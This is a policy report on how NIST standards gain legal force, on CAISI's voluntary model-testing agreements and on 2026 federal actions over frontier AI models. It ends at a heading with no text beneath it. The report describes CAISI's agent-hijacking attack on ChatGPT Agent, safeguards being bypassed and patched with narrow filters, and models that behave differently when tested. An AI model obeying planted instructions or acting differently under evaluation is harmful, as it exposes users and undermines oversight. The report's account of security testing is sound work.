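The Secretary of Commerce can make some NIST standards binding on federal agencies under section 11331 of title 40 of the U.S. Code. These Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS) cover matters such as encryption and the minimum security of government computers. NIST's statute requires the agency to draft the standards and submit them to the Secretary, with advice on how far each should be compulsory (govinfo). The Secretary then prescribes the standard and can make it "compulsory and binding" (OpenJurist), a power NIST's director lacks. Commerce divided the work on fabrics in much the same way.

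The Secretary has less freedom over security standards than over standards on other subjects. PolicyRisk's *Responsibilities for Federal Information Systems Standards*, a summary of section 11331, explains that the Secretary must make NIST's minimum security requirements compulsory. The president can reject or change any standard but cannot delegate that decision. Agencies may set stricter standards for their own systems. Section 11331 does not cover national security systems, such as those that control weapons or carry intelligence, which have separate rules.

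NIST's special publications are normally only guidance, but Special Publication 800-53, a long catalogue of security controls, became compulsory for agencies because a binding standard, FIPS 200, requires them to choose their detailed safeguards from it. FIPS 200, which the Secretary approved in 2006, also lists minimum requirements in seventeen areas, including staff training, access to systems and planning. Under planning, an agency must write a security plan for its systems and keep it up to date.

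Nobody fines an agency that falls short of the standards. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, reviews its security every year, and the Office of Management and Budget oversees compliance across agencies. In November 2014 the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, reported that eleven major systems were running without a valid security authorisation. He recommended that the agency consider shutting them down, but it kept them running. The next year it disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of about 22 million people. The missing authorisations may not have caused the breach, but the agency had ignored a compulsory standard for months without penalty.

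Section 11331 could probably apply to some of CAISI's work without any new law. If CAISI finished a method for testing how well a model resists attack, the Secretary could require agencies to use it before they ran a model on their own systems. An agency would then have to turn down any model whose developer refused the test, but the developer could still release the model to everyone else.

### How SP 800-171 came to bind defence contractors

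Military suppliers keep sensitive information, such as drawings of aircraft parts, on their own computers. NIST Special Publication 800-171, first published in 2015, describes how a company should protect information that is sensitive but not secret, which officials call "controlled unclassified information". NIST took most of the document's requirements from FIPS 200 and SP 800-53. Revision 2, from 2020, has 110 requirements. A company that does no work for the government does not have to follow them.

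The Defense Department makes a NIST standard compulsory for defence contractors through a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause requires "adequate security" for sensitive defence information, which generally means following NIST's SP 800-171, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review*. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply. They must also report cyber incidents and pass the clause on to certain subcontractors, so a small machine shop can come under NIST's requirements without dealing with the Pentagon.

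The department also decides which version contractors must follow, so NIST cannot make them adopt a revision by publishing it. NIST replaced Revision 2 with Revision 3 in May 2024, but the department's *About CMMC* page still lists the 110 requirements of Revision 2.

### One requirement, from NIST's text to a settlement

Requirement 3.12.4 of SP 800-171 calls for a system security plan, which derives from the plan that FIPS 200 requires of agencies. A company must describe where its computer system begins and ends, the environment it runs in, what it connects to and how the company meets each security requirement. Without the plan, an assessor can hardly tell which computers to examine.

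MORSECORP, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had Army and Air Force contracts that required it to follow SP 800-171 and to have such a plan. In a settlement announced in March 2025, the company admitted that it did not have a consolidated written plan for each covered system from January 2018 to January 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

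MORSECORP broke its contracts by failing to write a plan, but its liability for fraud came from requesting payment while knowing it had not met the contracts' security requirements. Under the False Claims Act, a law from the Civil War, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The government argued that the company's knowledge of its noncompliance made its payment requests false.

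The company had also misreported its security. Contractors score themselves on SP 800-171 by starting at 110 and subtracting points for each requirement they have not met, down to a minimum of -203. MORSECORP gave itself 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was -142, but the company did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

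MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. The settlement also covered safeguards it had not put in place and an outside email service whose security it had not checked, so the share of the sum for the missing plan can't be determined. The whistleblower who sued on the government's behalf received $851,000. Military investigators and government lawyers handled the case, and the department's announcement mentions NIST only as the source of the requirements.

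In November 2026 two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million, the largest public settlement of this kind so far. The government alleged that they too had lacked proper security plans for most of the period from 2018 to 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026). The companies did not admit liability, and the government identified no data theft. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counted it as the tenth settlement over this contract clause and SP 800-171.

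The law firm also found that whistleblowers had started 11 of the 17 cases under the Justice Department's wider effort against cybersecurity fraud, which began in 2021. Enforcement therefore depends heavily on employees who know what their company has failed to do and are willing to sue. It can also be slow, as MORSECORP settled seven years after its failures began. A settlement that late can still worry other contractors, but the process is too slow to help an official who has three weeks to stop a release.

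### Who checks the contractors

In 2020 the Defense Department introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a scheme for verifying that contractors follow the rules, because it did not want to rely on whistleblowers and companies' own scores. It simplified the scheme in 2021 and spent several years writing the regulations. The rule that set up the present version took effect on 16 December 2024, according to Red River's *CMMC Final Rule*. A second rule, published in September 2025 and effective on 10 November that year, let the department make certification a condition of winning a contract.

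The department planned to introduce the scheme in four phases. Phase 1, which relies on self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have brought in outside assessors for many contracts a year later, but the department suspended it on 13 July 2026. The scheme was still in Phase 1 in late November 2026.

| CMMC level | What the contractor must meet | Who assesses | Position in November 2026 |
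|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 15 basic requirements | The contractor, every year | In force |
| Level 2, self-assessed | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171 | The contractor, every three years | In force |
| Level 2, certified | The same 110 requirements | An accredited private company | Suspended |
| Level 3 | The 110, plus extra safeguards for some sensitive information | A Defense Department assessment centre | Suspended |

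The department said the cost was driving companies out of military work. It cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needed an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that could assess itself, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* reported that some suppliers also complained of long waits for audits. In September the department ordered its contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from both new and existing contracts.

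Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said another reason for reform was that an assessment records only a company's status on one day. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said. She also thought the scheme did little to help factories protect their production lines.

The settlements still support keeping outside assessors. LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, gave itself a perfect score of 110, and government assessors later gave it -170, according to National Law Review's *DOJ’s LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations*. The LOGZONE and MORSECORP cases show how far an unchecked self-assessment can be from the truth, but not how often contractors inflate their scores, because both are companies that got caught.

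As with the fastener law, companies objected to the cost of independent checks and the shortage of assessors, and the checks did not start on time. But defence contractors still have to follow SP 800-171, and the government carries out some assessments itself. Large contractors can also demand certification from their suppliers. In a summer 2026 survey, only 23.3 per cent of large contractors said they were relaxing that demand, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin, which ran the survey, sells certification services, so the result calls for some caution.

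The department may come back with a narrower scheme. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person business, told a House hearing on 18 November that preparing for and passing an outside assessment would cost his company just under $200,000. He said the department's task force had concluded that clearer labelling of sensitive information would do the most to reduce the number of companies facing such costs, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

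### State laws on AI and voting machines

A few states have given some legal effect to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, mostly by protecting companies that follow it. They do not punish a company simply for ignoring it.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Among other things, it prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, and a company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. The company also has a defence if it discovers the violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's generative AI profile, a 2024 supplement to the framework, or with another recognised framework. Complying with the profile is not enough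 on its own. It is also not always necessary, because a company that finds the violation through adversarial testing can use the defence without it.

Colorado's 2024 law was broader. It covered AI systems that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a flat, and it required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. A company that broke the law would have a defence if it found and fixed the violation and otherwise complied with NIST's framework or a comparable one. Legislators postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. In spring 2026 they moved to replace the law with a narrower one on automated decisions, due to start in January 2027. The replacement appears to leave out the defence based on NIST's framework.

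Montana took another approach in 2025, requiring a company that lets an AI system control critical infrastructure there to write a risk management policy that takes account of NIST's framework or a similar standard. The company can presumably decide not to follow parts of that guidance.

The framework is a poor fit for any of these laws because NIST wrote it to describe good results, not as a test that a company could pass or fail. It leaves companies to work out how to achieve those results. One item, for example, calls for a system's remaining risk to stay within the organisation's "risk tolerance", which the organisation sets itself, so a cautious company and a reckless one could both claim to comply. A Texas court would have to decide what "substantially complies" means, and none seems to have done so yet.

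These laws would also do little to help the official in the earlier example. Texas's main prohibition would probably not apply because the developer did not intend its model to help anyone make a biological weapon, and Colorado's law was about discrimination.

Under the Help America Vote Act of 2002, a committee chaired by NIST's director helps draft technical guidelines for voting systems, with technical support from NIST. The Election Assistance Commission, a separate federal agency, decides whether to adopt them. NIST also evaluates the laboratories that test voting machines and recommends laboratories to the commission, which accredits them and certifies machines that pass. The commission adopted the current guidelines, version 2.0, in February 2021 but did not certify a machine under them until 2025. The guidelines are voluntary under federal law, but many states require federal testing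 or certification for the machines their counties buy. A manufacturer that wants to sell in those states has to meet the guidelines, even though neither NIST nor the commission could force it to.

### Whether the arrangement would work for frontier models

NIST can remain non-regulatory because other bodies enforce its standards. When the Justice Department pursued MORSECORP, the company had no particular reason to quarrel with NIST, which had written the same 110 requirements for everyone. CAISI's tests of named models expose it to the kind of attack Ritchie made on the Bureau. If CAISI wrote the methods and someone else applied them, a developer with a bad result would have more reason to argue with the tester or the enforcer than with CAISI.

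But the arrangement needs a second body with power over the company. The Defense Department has that power because it is a customer, and some of its suppliers have few other customers. It can refuse a contract to a company that has not reported a score, and the Justice Department can sue one that reports a false score. A frontier developer earns most of its money from other customers. The government could put a similar clause in its contracts for AI models, requiring the developer to test each model by CAISI's method and report the results. But a developer that found the clause too burdensome could give up the government's business and still release the model.

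A body that makes a standard compulsory also needs something definite to enforce. It is fairly easy to check whether a company has a system security plan, though judging the plan's quality takes more skill. Measuring how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon is much harder. The result depends on the questions the testers ask, how long they keep trying, the person's existing knowledge and other tools, and which safeguards are on, so two competent teams could test the same model and disagree. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and may behave differently.

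NIST's guide on measuring uplift is still a draft. The final version will offer guidance on good practice but will not set a limit on uplift. Somebody would still have to choose that limit, which involves judgements about acceptable risk as well as measurement.

AI also changes faster than the subjects of NIST's older standards. The Defense Department can keep using a list of requirements from 2020 because a company still needs passwords, backups and a security plan, but an AI test from 2020 would be nearly useless today. If a law required one fixed version of a test, developers might soon be passing an obsolete one. If the law automatically adopted every new version, NIST would in effect be writing binding rules, and developers would start to fight over its drafts as manufacturers did over the fastener rules.

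Evaluation methods for frontier models therefore seem too unsettled to support a general pass mark that decides whether a developer may release a model, but they can support some narrower duties. A law could require a developer to write down how it tests for a few severe dangers, keep the results, report them truthfully and let an outside tester repeat the work. These duties resemble the security plan and the score in SP 800-171, and they would not depend on agreement on the best test.

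Davies's complaint about compliance applies here too, since a developer could keep excellent records of weak tests. But MORSECORP got into trouble largely because what it reported differed from what it knew, and a duty to report truthfully could catch a developer that did the same. The False Claims Act covers only claims on the government's money, so covering developers without federal contracts would require a separate law with its own penalties.

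Under such a law, the official with three weeks before a release could at least ask for the developer's own test results and expect an honest answer. If the developer had already found a way past the safeguards, the official would know within days. The official still could not delay the release, because none of these arrangements provides that power.

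## CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with AI developers, 2024 to 2026

CAISI gets access to unreleased models by asking developers for it. No contract clause or state law grants that access. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share their models with the office in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026. The results give a fair idea of what a testing office can do without legal power.

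### What the developers agreed to

The 2024 agreements were memoranda of understanding, which set out what the parties intend to do. OpenAI and Anthropic would each give CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

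NIST said the memoranda built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but the companies kept cooperating, and CAISI later renegotiated both agreements, according to MeriTalk.

The 2026 agreements also provide for tests before and after release. When NIST announced them, it described CAISI's arrangements with all the developers together, so it is unclear whether every company has accepted the same terms.

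The most valuable thing developers supply may be models with some or all of their safeguards removed. A company trains its model to refuse dangerous requests and often adds filters to catch those the model does not refuse. If a tester asks how to make a pathogen more infectious and the model refuses, the tester still does not know how much it could tell someone who got past the safeguards. CAISI cannot buy a version without safeguards because developers do not sell one. They frequently supply one to CAISI, but not necessarily every time.

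The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which matters for weapons because a good test question about a nuclear or biological weapon may itself be secret. The government specialists who take part in the tests give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from several agencies.

### The legal form

The 2024 memoranda are not legally binding, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024). If OpenAI stopped sharing its models, CAISI could not sue. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements did not specify their legal form.

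A cooperative research and development agreement, authorised by 15 U.S.C. § 3710a, would be firmer. Under such an agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and knowledge to a joint project but cannot give its partner money. CAISI has signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, according to NIST's list of the office's releases. It aims to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). These methods might eventually let a developer have a model tested without handing it over, and let CAISI keep its test questions secret from the developer.

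The duty of confidentiality in such a contract would cover what a developer told CAISI, such as a description of its safeguards. Section 3710a also lets the laboratory keep some results of the joint work from the public for up to five years, even if someone requests them under the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI could use that rule to withhold its own measurements of how well the safeguards worked. A memorandum of understanding does not by itself make these rules apply.

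NIST's announcements do not include the text of the agreements with the five developers. They also leave out how long before a release a developer must provide its model, whether it may withhold some models, and whether CAISI needs the developer's permission to publish the results. They do not mention any promise to keep the results from regulators.

The administration has been just as secretive about the voluntary testing framework that the president ordered in June 2026, in which CAISI has a part. As of August, it had still not disclosed the framework's contents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit group, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump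 Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What CAISI has tested

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that developers had not yet released. NIST's figure seems to include tests done after release, but NIST did not say how many tests were of each kind or how often a developer changed a model as a result.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published the results of joint tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Since then, CAISI's detailed published assessments have mostly covered Chinese models, beginning with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. For recent American models, the public depends largely on what the developers choose to report.

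### The DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

On 1 May 2026, CAISI published one of its most informative assessments, of a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI needed no agreement with DeepSeek because the company had released the model's weights. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes how CAISI ran the model itself on rented computers with suitable chips.

The testers used nine benchmarks, or sets of test problems, in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, which matters because a developer can train a model, deliberately or by accident, on problems already on the internet. CAISI had built one of these two, PortBench, in which a model must rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

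CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. To check that it had set the model up properly, it repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got the same result. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
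| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100 | 92 | 97 |

To combine such different scores, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability, θ, and each problem as an exam question with a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the problem is

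p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight. It put the abilities on a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a problem by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a problem that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

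CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The tests DeepSeek chose had made the model look as capable as American models only two months old. CAISI also found that the model cost less to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

The eight-month figure is an average and depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted. DeepSeek's model was close to the best American one in science and mathematics but far behind in hacking and rewriting programs. The hacking score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from only some of the challenges. The evaluation was still careful, and DeepSeek could not have prevented it. It came too late to affect the release because anyone could already download the weights.

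### A flaw that OpenAI fixed

The best-documented case of a developer acting on CAISI's advice involves ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses websites and uses a computer for a user. CAISI had early access to the product and learned how it was built, then attacked the released version in July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes what CAISI found.

CAISI found two security flaws that at first seemed harmless because OpenAI's other protections blocked attempts to exploit them. CAISI then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, an attack in which someone plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. The combined attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user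 had logged in. CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find the flaws.

OpenAI says it fixed them within one business day of hearing about them. The company had an interest in looking responsive, but NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms in general terms that both developers improved their security as a result of CAISI's work.

The case shows that voluntary testing can produce improvements quickly, but it was an easy case. OpenAI had a strong incentive to fix a vulnerability that could have exposed its customers' accounts, the repair took a day, and the product was already on sale, so no release had to be delayed.

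### What a developer can still refuse

Suppose the developer with the suspected biological weapons flaw has signed an agreement with CAISI. The official asks for the model three weeks before the release, but the developer's engineers are still changing it and send it only five days before. The official can complain, but unless the agreement sets a deadline, the developer has not broken it. Even if the developer has broken the agreement, the official cannot enforce a memorandum that is not legally binding.

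The team works through the weekend and finds that the trick gets past the safeguards. The developer adds a filter that blocks the exact wording the testers used. The testers rephrase the question and get another dangerous answer. A thorough repair would mean retraining part of the model for a month, and a competitor plans to release its own model next week. The developer decides that the filter is good enough and releases the model.

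NIST's announcements of the agreements mention no duty to fix a flaw or to delay a release until CAISI is satisfied, so a developer that did neither would not appear to break its agreement. Transformer reported that other federal agencies have no legal obligation to listen to CAISI's experts either.

### April to November 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, but he lasted four days. The department said it had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the formalities of joining, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). The Washington Post's sources said that he started work on a Monday, that the White House pushed him out that Thursday, and that officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed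 Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026).

The Post's version is more convincing, because a later Wall Street Journal story also reported that the White House asked Burns to resign. The administration was then in a dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen safeguards on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. Chris Fall, who had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term, succeeded Burns.

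Fall was in charge when NIST announced the three new agreements on 5 May. The announcement disappeared from NIST's website later that month, but the text survives in an e-mail bulletin that NIST sent on 5 May. According to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, White House officials had told CAISI to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order on AI testing. Removing the announcement does not cancel the agreements, and there are no reports that the three companies withdrew.

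Trump signed the order on 2 June. The following week the Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the order. CAISI kept testing models and sharing results inside the government. The Journal's sources disagreed about the motive. Cairncross had pushed for security to count for more in model testing, and some officials thought he and his allies wanted more control over the testing. Others in the administration were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

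Despite the halt, NIST published CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. Officials have not publicly explained why. They may have made an exception for Chinese models because a report on one could not embarrass an American developer.

Fall resigned three days later, after about three months in the job. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. Raman then took over as acting head (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). Earlier in the month that Fall resigned, the White House had started a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software flaws across the government, and had not named CAISI as a participant.

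In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News ran in November. The AP did not name the members. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August, but they asked how the administration decided when to restrict access to advanced models.

The White House was already involved in running CAISI when the plan to have three of the center's senior officials report to it became public on 12 October. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, according to CNA. That would have been around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration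 made its decisions on AI.

The informal reporting line that the Associated Press described in November may have been this plan or a looser version of it.

### Money and staff

Press reports put CAISI's annual budget at either $10 million or about $15 million, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress provided $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps agencies pay for better computer systems. The loan adds about $5 million a year, but only for two years, according to Transformer.

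The same difference explains why reports disagree about how much smaller CAISI's budget is than the British institute's. The Associated Press put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, while Transformer wrote that the British institute had almost six times as much. The two reports roughly agree on what Britain spends, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and six times $15 million is $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

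CAISI's staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. People with such experience are scarce, and Kratsios told a House committee in July that those who can test advanced models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted them to join the government for limited "tours of duty", and agreed that this would take more money. Burns's removal probably made recruiting harder, because the people who know most about testing frontier models have often worked at frontier developers, and a candidate from Anthropic could now reasonably wonder how long the job would last.

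### Which of these problems new powers would solve

The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but it seems to get more from developers than CAISI does. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the private reasoning of the systems that watch for misuse. OpenAI also stopped its automatic bans from interrupting the testers. The British team sent back more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, many of them before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. In 2026, according to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic both listed flaws found by the British institute in the documents published with their newest models, but none found by CAISI.

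Those documents contain only what the companies chose to include, and some of CAISI's findings may be classified. But if an office with no more power than CAISI can find more flaws, the law is probably not CAISI's main difficulty in testing. More money, more staff and steadier political support would help. Transformer also reported that the British institute had closer ties to the rest of its government. The institute's chief technology officer, for example, also advises the prime minister on AI.

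The turnover of directors and the halt to publication were political problems too. The White House could still have pushed out Burns if Congress had given CAISI the power to subpoena developers. The power to delay model releases might have given politicians more reason to control who ran the office. To protect CAISI's reports, Congress would need to require their publication, perhaps with exceptions for secrets, which would restrict the government rather than companies.

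CAISI's lack of legal power explains a smaller set of problems, which more money would not solve. With $100 million, CAISI could test models faster and more thoroughly, and developers might find its results harder to dismiss, but it still could not make a company submit a model, fix it properly or withhold it. No public report describes a developer with an agreement releasing a model over CAISI's objections. That may mean cooperation works well, but most results are unpublished, so outsiders would probably not hear about such a release.

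### Closer to the White House

Some people think moving CAISI closer to the White House would increase its influence, and events in June give this view some support. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government restricted access to it, but according to Transformer, the decision depended mostly on people the president listens to. An official who worked alongside those people would be more likely to get a test result to them in time. The Associated Press also reported the view that the office might gain prominence and perhaps funding.

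Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or suppress CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy on such powerful systems. Keeping CAISI in the Commerce Department would not guarantee its independence, since the department did not protect Allen Astin from a secretary who disliked his battery tests. Astin was reinstated partly because scientists outside the government could read his results and defend them, which few could do for a CAISI finding they had never seen.

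Developers have a different worry, because White House officials can pressure a company in more ways than CAISI can. Analysts told the Journal that developers might change their release plans if they feared national security officials would judge a model too risky and slow its release. A worried developer might send CAISI its model later, or with more of the safeguards left on. CAISI could then lose some of the cooperation it depends on without gaining any legal power to replace it.

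The effect would depend on what the White House did with the results. OpenAI, which has more to lose than most from a delayed release, lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's role and in June called for giving it more resources and responsibilities. OpenAI presumably prefers a familiar office whose testers can follow a technical argument to security agencies that might be less open about how they decide.

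## Compulsion through other agencies: the 2024 reporting rule and the 2026 export controls and executive order

When the government has wanted to compel AI developers, or to test their models in secret, it has turned to agencies other than NIST. President Biden had BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, collect mandatory reports on large AI models. In June 2026 the Secretary of Commerce used export law to take two of Anthropic's models off the market for more than two weeks. That month President Trump put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of deciding which models are good enough at hacking to need early government testing.

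### The reporting rule of 2024

Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing powerful AI models. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the armed forces. The Act lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. In its proposed rule on AI reporting, BIS explained that an earlier order had delegated this authority to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to BIS (Federal Register, 2024). BIS already had regulations and an approved survey process for using the power, and NIST had neither.

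On 26 January 2024, before it proposed the reporting rule, BIS sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. The rule, proposed on 11 September 2024, would have made the reports regular. A company would have had to notify BIS if it trained a model with more than 10^26 computational operations, or planned to do so within six months. It would also have had to report if it acquired a computing cluster with a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 operations a second and links between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second.

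A cluster at that limit, running at its theoretical peak, would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. Real training runs are less efficient, so a month is more realistic. BIS thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that almost no model then in use had needed that much computing.

Companies would e-mail BIS every quarter. BIS would send back questions, and companies would have 30 days to answer them and a week to answer any follow-up. The questions would cover training plans, who held a model's weights, how the company protected them from theft, and the results of red-team tests. BIS particularly wanted results from tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. Biden's order tied the test results to guidance that NIST was to write, so BIS would have required companies to report on tests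 that used NIST's method.

The proposed rule might have required the developer in the earlier example to disclose that it knew a way past its safeguards, but probably not in time. If its engineers had found the flaw in early May, the next quarterly notice would have been due in mid-July, and answers to BIS's questions a month later. The proposal also did not require companies to run any particular test or to fix the problems a test revealed.

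Hinckley Allen, a law firm, warned clients that the penalties could be civil or criminal. The Act allows a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison for wilfully refusing to report. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the developer's executives would probably take the prison term more seriously.

BIS had to justify all of this as a study of the defence industry. It argued that makers of aircraft, tanks and radar were adopting AI, so the government needed to know which models existed and whether they were reliable and secure. It wanted reports on dangerous abilities to judge whether to invest in defences against them. The argument is plausible but roundabout, and it gave BIS no basis for holding back a model that turned out to be dangerous.

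The reporting duty ended before anyone could see how well it worked. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule it called for, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Defense Production Act did not change, so another president could demand similar reports without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. The next president could also stop them again.

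### The letter of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, which it offered only to selected partners because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company, the American government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

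Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then reportedly told the government about a way around some of the safeguards. At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials called Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an Axios report relayed in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026). Anthropic did not withdraw them, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, anywhere in the world, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it switched both models off for everyone.

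The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said officials had described only a narrow trick, in which someone asks Fable to read a particular program and repair its flaws. It said the trick had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Two days after the letter, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts publicly supported Anthropic. Their view deserves weight, although some had presumably lost a tool they used.

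The administration was also in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. That made it harder to believe the decision was only about security. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official attributed the decision to Anthropic not taking the request to fix the problem seriously enough.

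### How access returned

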